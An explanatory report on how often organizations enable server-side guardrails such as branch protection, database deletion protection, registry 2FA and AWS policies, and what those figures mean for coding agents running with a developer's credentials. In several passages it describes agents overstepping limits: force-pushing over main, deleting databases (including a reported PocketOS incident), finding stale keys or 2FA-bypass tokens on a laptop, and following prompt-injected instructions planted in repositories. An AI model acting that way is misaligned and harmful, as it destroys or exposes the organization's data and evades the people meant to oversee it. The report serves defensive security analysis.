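# How often organizations enable server-side guardrails, and what that means for AI agents using developer credentials

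## What server-side guardrails are and how their adoption is counted

A server-side guardrail is a limit that an online service enforces on the requests it receives, whatever software sent them. A code host can block anyone from rewriting the history of a project's main branch. A cloud provider can refuse to delete a database, and a package registry, where programmers download shared libraries, can hold back a new release until a maintainer approves it. Administrators first set up these controls to protect against careless colleagues and stolen passwords. They gained a new use when developers began giving work to coding agents, programs in which a language model reads a codebase, edits files and runs commands, usually with the developer's own access. The damage an agent can do by mistake depends largely on which guardrails the organization has turned on. Several kinds of survey measure adoption,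 and their figures differ greatly, partly because they count different things.

### How an agent comes to hold a developer's credentials

An agent can use a developer's credentials without being given a password. The developer logs in once to each service, and the command-line tools keep the credentials on the laptop. Git stores a token or key, the AWS command-line tool reads its keys from a file in the home directory, and the package manager keeps a token in its settings. When the agent runs `git push`, git sends the stored credential to the code host, which matches it to the developer's account and applies that account's permissions.

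Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, works this way. It runs in the developer's terminal, and according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* it can run any command there that the developer could. *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) likewise concludes that coding agents on a personal laptop have their user's permissions and could find and use the secrets and logins stored there.

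In computer security, access of this kind is called ambient authority, which Miller, Yee and Shapiro defined in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003) as authority "that is exercised, but not selected, by its user". Git presents a credential that the agent never chose, so if the agent pushes to the production project when it meant the test project, the credential works there too. Miller and colleagues also observed that systems built on access lists attach permissions to broad identities such as user accounts, not to individual running programs. Code hosts and cloud providers work in roughly this way today. Unless the agent has its own account or token, its requests arrive under the same name as the developer's, and the service has no basis for treating them differently.

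Some protection exists on the developer's laptop. Claude Code copies each file before editing it, so the developer can undo the edit, but Anthropic notes that these checkpoints cannot cover actions on databases, outside services or deployments. For those, the developer relies on permission settings. Either the agent asks before it runs a command, or a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the ones it rates as risky. Both depend on the judgement of a model or of a person who may have already approved many prompts that day.

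*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) traces several kinds of agent failure to agents using real authority based on model judgements that may be wrong or manipulated. One example is prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read. Better detection reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Detection is harder in software repositories because their documentation often contains real commands, so a planted command can look much like a legitimate setup instruction. The paper concludes that explicit constraints should determine what an agent may do, rather than the model's beliefs, which someone can manipulate.

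A server-side guardrail is one such constraint. The service applies it after the request has left the laptop, so the check doesn't depend on the model's reasoning or on any text that misled the model. *Amazon RDS Now Provides Database Deletion Protection* (2018), from Amazon Web Services (AWS), introduced a setting that blocks the deletion of databases. It states that the block applies in the web console, the command-line tool and the programming interface (API), so an agent blocked in one will also be blocked in the others. Most server-side guardrails limit what an agent can destroy or publish, but do little to stop it from reading or copying data.

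### Code hosts, cloud resources and package registries

An agent tidying up its work might run `git push --force` on main, the branch from which a team builds its product. This replaces the shared history with the agent's local copy and can remove commits that colleagues have added in the meantime. Code hosts such as GitHub and GitLab can reject the push. GitHub does this through branch protection, a set of rules for branches whose names match a pattern. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, each rule blocks force pushes and deletion of the matching branches by default, and an administrator can add conditions, such as requiring an approving review or passing tests before a merge. GitHub's newer form of this control is called rulesets.

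The equivalent request in the cloud is deleting a database. AWS's managed database service, RDS, accepts a one-line command that removes a database, skips the final backup copy and discards the automated backups in the same region. A person doing this in the web console must first type "delete me", which might prevent a mistake. The command-line version described in AWS's *Deleting a DB instance* has no such step, so an agent at a terminal doesn't have to confirm the deletion. If deletion protection is on, AWS rejects the request. Without it, a user or an automated pipeline can delete a database in one action, as the cloud-security company Prowler warns in *RDS instance has deletion protection enabled*. An agent erased production data at the software company PocketOS in this way.

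Cloud providers offer related controls. Versioning keeps earlier copies of a stored file after someone overwrites or deletes it, but it doesn't block either action. A service control policy (SCP) limits what every member account in an AWS organization can do, whatever permissions the account's own administrators have granted.

When a maintainer runs `npm publish`, the new version becomes available to anyone who installs the package from npm, the main JavaScript package registry, and a faulty or malicious version can reach other companies' systems within hours. The registry can require two-factor authentication (2FA), a second proof of identity such as a tap on a security key, which an agent cannot supply by itself. npm's *Staged publishing* describes another safeguard, in which the upload goes to a holding area and a maintainer must approve it with a second factor before the public can install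 it. A third option, trusted publishing, accepts releases from a build workflow that the maintainer has registered beforehand, using a short-lived token, so no publishing token is stored on a laptop where an agent could use it.

### How a control comes to be on

Branch protection on GitHub is opt-in, so a branch has none until someone writes a rule for it. A survey of an opt-in control therefore measures effort and awareness. Low figures are unsurprising even among competent teams, since a survey counts teams that forgot to enable the control the same as teams that decided against it.

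GitLab protects each project's default branch from the start. According to GitLab's *Default branch*, the standard level, "Fully protected", lets no one force push, though an administrator can choose a weaker level or no protection. When a control is on by default, its adoption rate mostly reflects how many people left the setting alone. The rate also depends on the age of the projects or packages counted. npm, which GitHub owns, made 2FA the default for new packages in December 2025, but according to GitHub's *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available* (2025), existing packages kept their old settings. After such a change, the rate across all packages would rise slowly even if every new package had the control.

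A guardrail's default can depend on how a resource is created. RDS turns on deletion protection by default for databases created in the web console, but AWS's *CreateDBInstance* lists the default as off for those created through the API. Scripts, infrastructure tools and agents use the API, so a database that an agent creates from the command line starts without deletion protection unless the request enables it.

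Some controls are mandatory. *Two factor authentication across package registries* (2026) names two registries that require 2FA for everyone: PyPI, the Python registry, since January 2024, and NuGet, the .NET registry, since 2022. Adoption among their accounts is 100% by rule, so it is more useful to ask which actions the rule covers. Mandates can also be partial. npm has imposed 2FA in cohorts, beginning in February 2022 with the maintainers of the 100 packages that the most other packages depend on. Those 100 are a tiny share of npm's 5.7 million packages but a much larger share of what developers install.

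### What an adoption rate counts

An adoption rate is the share of a given population in which a control is on, so readers can't interpret the rate without knowing that population. Suppose, for example, that ten organizations have 100 repositories each. Nine of them protect only the repository for their main product, and the tenth protects none. All ten push code equally often, and half of each organization's pushes go to its main product.

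| What the survey counts | Adoption rate |
|---|---|
| Organizations with at least one protected repository | 90% |
| Pushes that go to a protected repository | 45% |
| Repositories with protection | 0.9% |
| Organizations that protect every repository | 0% |

All four figures are correct. The 90% figure is the best guide for an agent that works only on the main product. But an agent with its developer's token can reach every repository the developer can write to, including those nobody asked it to work on, so the 99 open repositories are the relevant figure for that agent. Reporting that "90% of organizations use branch protection" would be accurate but would describe that agent's situation poorly.

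Real surveys have the same difficulty. The monitoring company Datadog reported in *State of Cloud Security* (2026) that 55% of organizations had a data perimeter in AWS, meaning policies that admit requests only from trusted accounts or networks. The survey covered Datadog customers with at least one storage bucket, private network endpoint or organization-wide policy. An organization counted as having a perimeter if at least one statement in any policy used one of a list of conditions, such as a check on the caller's network address. A company with 2,000 buckets and one such policy therefore counts the same as a company that covers all of them. When Datadog looked only for perimeters set through SCPs, which can cover many accounts at once, the share fell to 2.3%.

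Which repositories a study includes matters as much as the unit it counts. GitHub's free plan offers branch protection for public repositories but not for private ones, so a scan of public repositories, however large, cannot represent private repositories on free accounts, where the adoption rate is zero.

### Controls that are on but do not apply

A guardrail's adoption rate in a given population is an upper limit on how often it would stop an agent there, because the guardrail must also cover the resource at risk and apply to the credential the agent is using.

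An enabled guardrail can leave gaps that are easy to miss. GitLab's default protects one branch per project, and a release branch with another name needs its own rule. GitLab's *Protected branches* explains that when several rules match the same branch, the most permissive one applies for most settings, so adding a looser rule can undo a strict one. In AWS's Aurora databases, which group several instances into a cluster, deletion protection applies to the cluster, and AWS states that anyone with the permission can still delete the instances inside it. Prowler's check passes such an instance if its cluster has the setting on. Deleting the instances doesn't delete the data, which Aurora stores at the cluster level, but it can take the application down. Deletion protection also doesn't block commands inside the database, so an agent with the database password can empty every table while the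 setting is on.

It is harder to tell from outside whether a rule applies to a given credential. By default, the restrictions in a GitHub branch rule do not apply to people with admin permissions on the repository, and someone has to tick a separate option to include them. Many developers are admins of the repositories they created, so an agent on such a developer's laptop can push past a required review that would stop a colleague without admin permissions. This exemption counts for little in survey tools. OpenSSF Scorecard, an automated tool that scores repositories from 0 to 10 on security practices, awards points for branch protection in tiers. It checks whether the rules include administrators only in the last tier, so a repository that exempts them can still score 9. The tool covers only default and release branches.

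According to npm's *Configuring two factor authentication*, publishing a package requires either 2FA on the account or an access token configured to bypass it. Maintainers made bypass tokens for build systems, which cannot tap a security key. An agent that finds one on a laptop can publish without a second factor, however well the owner protects the login. Since July 2026, GitHub has barred these tokens from creating other tokens or changing a package's maintainers, and they are due to lose direct publishing around January 2027 under the schedule in GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026). npm warns that adding staged publishing does not by itself make an account more secure, and advises maintainers to delete their bypass tokens and forbid publishing by token in each package's settings.

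Some credentials let their holder turn the guardrail off. A GitLab Maintainer can unprotect a branch by default, and any account with permission to run `modify-db-instance` can turn off a database's deletion protection with that one command.

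## Scans of public repositories: branch protection in OpenSSF Scorecard data

Outsiders can read part of a public repository's branch rules, so researchers can survey public code on a scale that isn't possible with private code. Most of these surveys use Scorecard, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the nonprofit Linux Foundation, introduced in November 2020, according to *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026). OpenSSF now runs the tool every week on a million open-source projects, chosen by how many other projects depend on them directly, and publishes the results. The list includes only projects on GitHub and excludes private company repositories.

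### How the Branch-Protection check works

Scorecard runs 18 checks by default. Its Branch-Protection check queries GitHub for the protection rules or rulesets that apply to the default and release branches, and compares them with five tiers.

| Tier | Score on completing it | Requirements in every scan | Extra requirements when an administrator's token runs the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Block force pushes; block branch deletion | None |
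| 2 | 6 | At least one approving review before a merge | Changes go through a pull request; the branch is up to date before a merge; someone approves the most recent push |
| 3 | 8 | At least one automated status check passes before a merge | None |
| 4 | 9 | At least two approving reviews; review by the code owners | None |
| 5 | 10 | None | New commits cancel old approvals; the rules bind administrators too |

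A repository must complete one tier before it earns points from the next, so a project that requires two reviewers but allows force pushes scores less than 3. Repositories seem to earn partial points within a tier, since the documentation gives the reviewer requirement twice the weight of the other requirements in Tier 2. A repository that blocks force pushes but allows deletion can probably score 1 or 2, and a survey that counts every score above 0 would include it.

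GitHub shows some branch-protection settings only to a token with administrator access. Scorecard's documentation lists five, including whether the rules bind administrators and whether old approvals lapse after a new commit. When a scan uses an ordinary token, Scorecard treats all five as met. According to OpenSSF's setup instructions, maintainers who want a complete result must create a token that can read administration settings. Researchers scanning other people's projects do not have such a token.

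The choice of token can change the score substantially. If a project meets every requirement in the middle column but doesn't require branches to be up to date before a merge, an outsider's scan gives it 10. A scan with an administrator's token finds Tier 2 incomplete and gives it less than 6. The outsider's scan also can't show whether administrators are exempt, which matters for an agent on an administrator's laptop. With rulesets, any token can read all of these settings, and Scorecard counts the rules as binding administrators only if the bypass list is empty.

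Some scans return −1 instead of a score. *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (Kalu, Thiruvathukal and colleagues, 2026) explains that 0 means the repository failed the check, while −1 means Scorecard could not evaluate it. A GitHub user described one cause in *Getting a score -1 due to Branch-Protection check* (2022). GitHub refused the token's request for branch data, and the check ended in an internal error. Some analysts drop these results and others count them as 0, and this choice can change the measured adoption rate by many percentage points.

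A score of 0 can also be wrong. In July 2025 Sandra Parsick reported on the mailing list of the Apache Maven build tool that Maven already had a rule against force pushes on its master branch. Scorecard still credited the Maven plugin she checked with none of the branch-protection requirements. She proposed recreating the rule as a ruleset so that outsiders could see it. In a reply quoting her message, Maarten (2025) asked whether a force push could still reach GitHub through the copy of the code on Apache's own server, which synchronizes with GitHub in both directions.

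Parsick copied the tiers from the documentation as it stood on 29 July 2025, and they match the middle column above. An older version of OpenSSF's check page put the administrator rule in Tier 1. The project's question-and-answer page still did so in 2024, after the main documentation had moved the rule to Tier 5. Scores from different years are therefore only roughly comparable, especially for scans that used an administrator's token. Scorecard's code now also breaks the check into eleven yes-or-no tests, listed on pkg.go.dev, and one of them covers only force pushes. That result would be more useful than a score for judging what an agent could destroy, but most surveys publish scores instead.

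### Branch protection in 146,951 npm repositories

The largest recent study is *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (Zahan and Williams, 2025). They started with every npm package in deps.dev, Google's database of open-source packages, and narrowed the set in five steps.

| Step | Remaining |
|---|---|
| npm packages in the database | 2,119,044 |
| Packages linked to a GitHub repository | 1,241,732 |
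| Packages that declare at least one dependency | 1,159,891 |
| Packages that at least one other package depends on | 264,413 |
| Repositories that hold only one package | 172,999 |
| Repositories with a Scorecard result | 146,951 |

The final set is about 7% of the starting number. The largest cut removed nearly 900,000 packages that no other package uses. Many of those are presumably experiments and abandoned projects, so leaving them out probably raised the adoption rate. Zahan and Williams then dropped repositories that publish several packages, because their statistical models would have counted the same Scorecard result more than once. This may have lowered the rate, since some large, well-staffed projects organize their code that way. At the last step, about 26,000 repositories had no Scorecard result. The researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found that most had become private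 or disappeared from GitHub.

For branch protection, 85.9% of the repositories scored 0 and 14% scored between 1 and 10. Only seven returned −1, so how missing results are treated makes no difference in this study. Scorecard found some protection in about 20,600 repositories and none in about 126,000.

Code review was more common, but 74.6% still scored 0 and 24% scored above 0. Unlike the Branch-Protection check, which examines settings, the Code-Review check examines roughly the last 30 commits for an approval or a merge by someone other than the author. Reviews by bots or AI systems don't count. Two or more unreviewed changes by humans bring the score to 0, so a score above 0 means that people reviewed nearly every recent human change.

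Developers reviewed changes in 24% of repositories, but only 14% had any visible protection, so at least 10% had review without a rule that required it. In those repositories review is only a convention, and GitHub will accept a push straight to the main branch from an agent that doesn't follow it.

### Do protected projects have better security?

Zahan and Williams also tested whether repositories that follow these practices have better security outcomes. They used three measures: the number of known, unfixed vulnerabilities in a project and its dependencies; how long a project keeps using a vulnerable dependency after a fix is available; and how long it takes to update outdated dependencies of any kind. The second measure exists for only 15% of the packages, because the others had no vulnerable dependencies or never replaced them.

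The researchers used regression to relate each repository's overall Scorecard score to each outcome, adjusting for age, size, contributors, downloads and number of dependencies. They also matched high-scoring repositories with low-scoring ones that were similar in those respects and compared their outcomes. They then applied matching to individual practices.

| Outcome | Higher overall score, by regression | Higher overall score, by matching | Branch protection, by matching | Code review, by matching |
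|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfixed vulnerabilities | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer | More |
| Delay in replacing vulnerable dependencies | Shorter | Longer | Longer | Longer |
| Delay in updating any dependency | Shorter | Shorter | Longer | Longer |

The two methods gave opposite results for how quickly projects replaced vulnerable dependencies. Projects with higher scores replaced them sooner in the regression but took about 75 days longer in the matched comparison. When Zahan and Williams split the sample, high scores were associated with faster replacement in larger, newer projects with many contributors and slower replacement in small, old projects. They suggest that security practices add work that small teams struggle to keep up with.

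Branch protection was associated with fewer vulnerabilities but slower updates. Code review was associated with worse results on all three measures. Zahan and Williams suggest that reviewers discover more vulnerabilities, which could explain the higher count but doesn't obviously explain the slower updates. The sizes of these effects are less reliable than their directions. Zahan and Williams interpret their regression coefficient of −1.4 as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities for each extra Scorecard point, but in the kind of model they used, that coefficient would normally mean about 75% fewer.

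None of these outcomes measures force pushes or deleted branches, so the study provides no evidence on whether branch protection prevents the accidents an agent might cause. Its data also come from a single point in time, so any link between branch rules and fewer vulnerabilities might exist because well-funded teams have both.

### What the 14% leaves open

Many npm repositories are dormant, and a dormant repository with no branch rules is less worrying than an active one. Scorecard's Maintained check measures activity over the previous 90 days. It gives 10 to a project with at least one commit a week, a partial score for some lesser activity, and 0 to an archived or inactive project. In the npm data, 86.7% scored 0. The Python registry looks similar, as *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* cites earlier data in which 75.9% of PyPI packages scored 0. A score of 0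 doesn't always indicate neglect, because some small libraries are finished.

Agents mostly work in code that people are still changing, so it would be more useful to know what share of the active repositories have protection. The two published totals cannot answer that. Imagine 1,000 repositories in the same proportions, 140 protected and 133 active:

- If all 133 active repositories are among the 140 protected ones, every active repository has protection.
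- If all 140 protected repositories are among the 867 inactive ones, no active repository has protection.

Both arrangements fit the published totals exactly, so the totals are consistent with any protected share of active repositories from 0% to 100%. If a share P of repositories is protected and a share M is active, the share that is both lies between max(0, P + M − 1) and min(P, M). Dividing these limits by M gives the range for the protected share of active repositories. Here the limits are 0 and 0.133 and M is 0.133, so the range is 0% to 100%.

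Another number in the same study lowers the upper limit. Zahan and Williams calculated how closely the security practices and project characteristics moved together, pair by pair, using Spearman correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. The highest value among these pairs was 0.61, between the number of contributors and code review. If every active repository had protection, the correlation between the Maintained and Branch-Protection scores would be about 0.97, which is well above that maximum. A correlation of 0.61 or less means that at most about 68% of active repositories can have protection. (The calculation treats each check as a split between 0 and anything higher, which loses little when more than 85% of repositories tie at 0.)

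The lower limit is still 0%, although it would be odd for active projects to have less protection than dormant ones, and older Sonatype data suggest the opposite.

### Scans from 2025 and 2026

Research software had some branch protection at about twice the npm rate. In *Evaluating Software Supply Chain Security in Research Software*, Hegewald and Beyer (2025) studied 3,248 GitHub repositories, most of them for programs that had passed peer review at the *Journal of Open Source Software*. They used OpenSSF's weekly scan results where available and ran Scorecard on the rest in April 2025. After they removed inconclusive results, 69.6% of repositories scored 0 on branch protection, so about 30% had some protection, and 0.1% scored 10.

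Hegewald and Beyer also reported individual settings, which are easier to relate to agents. In 27% of repositories, the rules blocked both force pushes and branch deletion, so they would reject an agent's attempt to rewrite the main branch. Only 15.1% required an approving review before a merge, which would make an agent's ordinary changes wait for a reviewer. Administrators could still be exempt in either group.

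The research repositories were also more active, with 36.5% scoring above 0 on Maintained. Fewer repositories had protection than were active, so by the same rule, between 0% and about 83% of the active repositories had protection.

The newest figures cover a small sample. Dudhaiya, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *AgOSS*, ran Scorecard on 66 repositories that agriculture relies on, from farm-management platforms to the operating systems inside field sensors. Fifteen scored above 0 on branch protection, 33 scored 0, and Scorecard could not evaluate the other 18. The adoption rate depends on what one does with those 18:

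| Treatment of the 18 unevaluated repositories | Share with some branch protection |
|---|---|
| Count them as unprotected | 23% |
| Leave them out | 31% |
| Count them all as protected | 50% |

Scorecard failed to evaluate 6 of the 11 general-purpose repositories but only 12 of the 55 made specifically for agriculture. The general-purpose projects average 983 contributors, compared with 17 for the agricultural ones, and the five that Scorecard could evaluate scored clearly higher. Leaving out the unevaluated repositories therefore probably understates protection in this sample.

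Dudhaiya and colleagues tested whether farming software is less secure than other software. Farming projects initially had much lower overall Scorecard scores, but most of the gap disappeared when the researchers compared projects of similar size and activity. In their regression, the number of contributors was the only factor that clearly raised the overall score. Team size would affect branch protection too, since someone who works alone has no colleague to approve a pull request. But a solo maintainer can still block force pushes and deletions, so team size doesn't explain a missing Tier 1.

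Kalu and colleagues found a similar pattern in January 2026, although they published overall Scorecard scores, not a branch-protection rate. The median was 2.9 out of 10 for 5,937 research repositories and 3.9 for 2,575 Apache Software Foundation repositories. Research projects run by a community or foundation had a median of 3.6, and those with a single maintainer had a median of 2.7. These medians are weak evidence about any one guardrail because an overall score averages many checks, and OpenSSF cautions that the score does not show which individual practices a repository follows.

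### Older figures

The best-known high figure comes from *How Top Open Source Projects Protect Code* (2026) by Arnica, a security company that sells tools for managing access to source code. It reports that 52% of the 250 most-starred projects on GitHub used branch protection. The article is dated June 2026, but its worked example is a pull request from August 2021, so the data are probably about five years old. Arnica checked only whether a policy was enabled and did not grade it in tiers as Scorecard does, so a single loose rule might qualify.

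Arnica's figures support the link with team size, as protected projects averaged 337 contributors and unprotected ones 184. Its breakdown by workload has no results for unprotected projects with more than 2,000 pull requests a year, which suggests that all 24 projects in that busiest group had protection on. However, the most-starred projects are a tiny and unusual group, and few developers work mainly on one.

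The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, scanned 1,026 of its own repositories and found that more than 80% had no branch protection. Its report is undated, but it followed a grant from OpenSSF's Alpha-Omega project, which places it around 2022. Because GitHub limits how many requests a token can make, the foundation ran the scan without administrator permissions, which it said made the branch-protection results less thorough.

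Eclipse developers often reviewed changes even without branch protection. Only about 25% of the repositories had few or no code reviews. Since more than 80% had no protection and about 75% had regular review, at least 55% had regular review without protection. The npm data showed the same gap between reviewing changes and requiring review, but it was far smaller. The foundation found the Eclipse result encouraging because teams that already review their changes should accept a rule requiring it. But those repositories were as open to an agent with a developer's credentials as ones where nobody reviewed anything.

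About half of the Eclipse repositories had received few or no commits in the previous 90 days. Even if every protected repository was in the active half, protection covered no more than about 40% of active repositories.

Sonatype's *Open Source Security Practices* is the broadest of the older sources. Sonatype, which sells tools for managing open-source dependencies, analyzed OpenSSF's scans from June 2022 and July 2023. In the later scan, 1,176,407 projects averaged 0.24 out of 10 on branch protection, and Java projects averaged twice as high as JavaScript projects. Sonatype counted scores of −1 as 0, which may have lowered the averages.

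Sonatype compared the two years and found declines in practices related to branch protection, but it gave no trend for branch protection itself. Over 24,000 projects stopped counting as maintained, and fewer than 13,000 started to. The number of projects with any code review fell by more than 15%, and by 8.6% among maintained projects. Changes to Scorecard complicate the comparison, but Sonatype concluded that the changes to the code-review check had made it easier to pass.

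Sonatype found that maintained projects, about 10% of the total, scored 3.8 times the overall average on branch protection, or about 0.9 out of 10. In Hegewald and Beyer's data, repositories with any branch protection averaged about 4.6. If protected projects in Sonatype's data had the same average, about 20% of the maintained projects had protection in 2023.

A second estimate uses the npm study. If active npm repositories were 3.8 times as likely to have protection as npm repositories in general, about 53% of them would have it. This estimate is rough because it treats a ratio of average scores as a ratio of shares and mixes data from different years. Both estimates fall below the 68% limit, so a plausible range for active public repositories is a fifth to a half. Even at the top of that range, about half of active repositories have no branch protection that Scorecard can detect.

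## Vendor telemetry: cloud accounts and private code

Figures for private repositories and cloud accounts come from monitoring and security companies, whose customers let them read settings and activity logs. These vendors can see settings that Scorecard's public scans can't read, but only in organizations that bought their products. They also sell remedies for many of the problems they report.

The November 2026 edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* covers thousands of customer organizations that use AWS, Microsoft Azure or Google Cloud, and most of its data come from September 2026. Datadog explains its method in unusual detail, including the log searches it ran.

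### From log entries to percentages

Many companies deploy software through GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automating builds and releases. A workflow that deploys to the cloud has to log in to the cloud provider. It can use a long-lived key stored in GitHub's settings. With keyless authentication, GitHub instead confirms the workflow's identity to the provider, which issues a credential that soon expires.

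Datadog measured how many organizations use each method. For AWS, it worked from CloudTrail, the AWS activity log:

1. It searched for successful requests in which a GitHub workflow exchanged its identity for a temporary credential.
2. It searched for successful requests that used the long-lived key of an IAM user, an account that exists only inside AWS and has its own password or keys.
3. It kept only the requests that came from internet addresses belonging to GitHub's build machines.
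4. It sorted the organizations by the kinds of request that remained.

It ran similar searches on the Google Cloud and Azure logs.

| How the organization's GitHub Actions pipelines log in | AWS | Google Cloud | Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyless authentication only | 54% | 22% | 5% |
| Both methods | 22% | 13% | 52% |
| Long-lived credentials only | 24% | 65% | 43% |

Each column adds up to 100%, so the percentages leave out organizations whose logs contained neither kind of request. On AWS, the share using only keyless authentication was 37% in 2024 and 45% in 2025, and has risen since. On Azure, 5% of organizations use keyless authentication exclusively, but 57% have at least one keyless pipeline, compared with 35% on Google Cloud. Exclusive use is still the better measure of safety, because one leftover key is enough to cause damage.

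The filter on internet addresses probably inflates the top row, because companies can run GitHub Actions jobs on their own machines, whose addresses are not on GitHub's list. About 35% of enterprises had such long-running machines in 2024, according to Wiz's *2025 State of Code Security* (2025), a cloud-security company's study of its customers' code. Datadog would count a company as exclusively keyless if it ran one keyless pipeline on GitHub's machines and ten pipelines with stored keys on its own. Datadog's searches would also miss any pipeline that didn't run while it was collecting data.

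Keyless authentication gives only limited protection against a coding agent on a laptop. It removes a deployment key that a developer might have copied to the machine, but the developer's own credentials are still there. Even without a cloud credential, an agent that can push to the branch that triggers deployment can get the pipeline to deploy its code, usually with broad permissions. Branch rules are the guardrail that matters in that case, and a company can have fully keyless pipelines with no branch rules.

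Pipelines also run code that outsiders can change. A workflow can refer to a shared component, called an action, by a version label, but the action's owner can later move that label to different code. The workflow can instead pin the action to a hash that identifies the exact code. In Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* (2026), 4% of organizations pinned every public action they used, and 71% never pinned any. That study has no figure for branch protection.

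### Data perimeters in AWS

Datadog's 55% figure for data perimeters combines several ways of limiting requests to trusted accounts or networks. Most organizations in the count had set up their perimeter on individual storage buckets.

| Where the policy applies | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One storage bucket | 33% | 47% |
| Traffic through one private network connection to AWS | 13% | 19% |
| Callers in the organization's member accounts, through an SCP | 0.7% | 2.3% |
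| Resources in the member accounts, whoever is calling, through a resource control policy (RCP) | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Any of these | 40% | 55% |

The separate rows add up to more than 55% because some organizations use several methods. SCPs and RCPs require AWS Organizations, the service for managing a company's accounts together. Datadog found that 96% of organizations use it, so nearly all could set a perimeter across many accounts at once, but only about one in 40 does.

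Datadog's denominator includes every customer with at least one S3 bucket. Almost any company that stores data in AWS has one, so this excludes few customers. Counting only users of AWS Organizations would raise the SCP figure slightly, from 2.3% to about 2.4%.

The numerator is a bigger problem because Datadog's published rule counts any statement with a listed condition, including statements that grant access, even though its text describes bucket perimeters as explicit denials. For example, a bucket policy might let an AWS logging service write files as long as the logs come from the company's own account. That policy would count as a perimeter, although it doesn't restrict anyone in the company. For 2026, Datadog also counted three conditions that AWS released in August 2025, which may explain a little of the rise from 40%.

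Even a real perimeter would often fail to stop an agent's mistake, because it mainly limits where a credential works and which accounts it can reach. The table compares a thief with a developer's stolen key to an agent using the same key on the developer's laptop.

| What the policy checks | Thief on another network | Agent on the developer's laptop, on the company network |
|---|---|---|
| The caller belongs to the organization | Allowed | Allowed |
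| The request comes from the company's network | Refused | Allowed |
| The resource belongs to the organization | Can read or delete company data, but can't write it to an outside AWS account | Same as the thief |

In the middle row, the perimeter stops the thief but not the agent, which runs on an approved machine and can delete a database as easily as the developer could. A network check would help more with an agent that runs on an outside company's servers, since its requests would come from an unapproved address. The check in the last row could stop an agent from following planted instructions to copy files to an attacker's bucket.

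Datadog's 2.3% counts only SCPs that contain perimeter conditions, so it doesn't measure how many organizations use SCPs at all. It could leave out a company whose SCP forbids everyone except an emergency team to delete databases, though that rule would be far more useful against an agent's mistakes than perimeter conditions. Datadog gives no adoption rate for SCPs of that kind.

SCPs also have no effect in the management account, from which a company administers its other accounts. AWS advises customers to keep ordinary workloads out of this account, but Datadog found that 14% of organizations ran virtual machines in it in 2026, up from 9% in 2025. The company's SCPs do not restrict an agent using a developer's credentials for that account.

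### Console logins and old access keys

Datadog found that 37% of organizations had people logging in to the AWS web console as IAM users, down from 41% in 2025 and 45% in 2024. About half of these organizations relied only on IAM users, and the rest also used single sign-on, where staff log in through one central company account. The other 63% used only single sign-on.

These percentages come from console logins, where a person usually enters a password in a browser. An agent at a terminal normally uses access keys, so Datadog's data on keys are more relevant. Among IAM users with an active key, 43% had a key less than a year old, and 30% had one more than three years old, up from 20% in 2023. The share of Google Cloud service accounts with keys more than three years old rose from about 17% to 29% over the same period. In Microsoft's identity service, the equivalent share fell from about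 17% in 2024 to 13%.

A three-year-old key left in a settings file still works, and an agent searching a laptop for a way to finish its task could find it. Many such keys are probably no longer needed. In the 2024 edition, Datadog found that 60% of IAM users had an active key more than a year old, and that more than half of those users had credentials nobody had used for 90 days.

Single sign-on reduces this risk by giving command-line tools credentials that expire, usually within hours. Expiry protects well against a leaked credential that turns up months later, but it does little about an agent's mistakes, because the agent can do anything the developer can until the credentials expire.

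### What happens when a default is left alone

More than one in five organizations now use AI models hosted by a cloud provider. When a customer sets up Foundry, Azure's service for this, Azure automatically creates long-lived keys that work immediately. Datadog found that 97% of Azure organizations left this behavior unchanged, which suggests that very few customers change a default that already works. On Bedrock, the AWS equivalent, 17% of organizations used long-lived keys designed for the service. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the Azure one covers organizations where keys are available and the Bedrock one covers organizations that used them.

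Safer defaults seem to have a similar effect in the other direction. In April 2023, AWS began turning on its public access block by default for new storage buckets. By September 2024, Datadog found the block on 79% of buckets, up from 73% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of Azure storage containers open to the public fell from 5% to 2.6%, after Microsoft began blocking public access by default on new storage accounts. The defaults may not explain the whole change, since Datadog also credited greater awareness.

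A clearer comparison comes from an AWS setting that makes virtual machines use a safer method for fetching their own credentials. In Datadog's 2024 data, the setting was on for 42% of running machines launched in the two weeks before collection and 10% of those more than a year old. In the meantime, AWS had added ways to turn it on by default, but only for new machines. As with npm's 2FA default, adoption with defaults like these rises only as new resources replace old ones, which can be slow for production databases.

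The same data show a gap like the one between reviewing code and requiring review. In the two weeks before the count, 70% of the machines had used only the safer method, but just 32% had the setting that enforces it. Nobody had turned the setting on for more than a third of the machines, even though doing so would have disrupted no one.

### Branch protection in private repositories

Wiz's 2025 study uses 2024 data from hundreds of thousands of repositories on GitHub, GitLab and Azure DevOps, Microsoft's code host. Branch protection was on in 31% of private repositories and 66% of public ones, according to Laliberte and Nachreiner, who went through the full report in *ByBit Says Bye to $1.4 billion*, a 2025 podcast episode from the security company WatchGuard. The study's public summaries don't mention branch protection.

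Nachreiner thought that companies relax because they assume a private repository is already safe. That would be a mistake with agents, because making a repository private doesn't restrict an agent that already has access through a developer's token.

The public figure is far above the 14% that Scorecard found among npm projects, probably because the two studies covered different kinds of owners. The public repositories in Wiz's data belong to companies that pay for security tools, while npm has many small personal projects.

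GitLab's default branch protection may explain part of the 31% figure for private repositories. According to the podcast, GitHub made up 81% of the Wiz data, GitLab 13% and Azure DevOps 6%. About 35% of the GitHub repositories were public, compared with less than 10% on the other two hosts. If the 81/13/6 split is by repository, GitLab held about 17% of the private ones. GitLab protects the default branch unless someone changes the setting, so nearly all of those projects may have had protection. They would then account for about 17 of the 31 percentage points, and the remaining 14 points would imply a rate of about 17% for private repositories on GitHub and Azure DevOps. If Wiz counted only GitHub repositories for this statistic, the GitHub rate is 31%.

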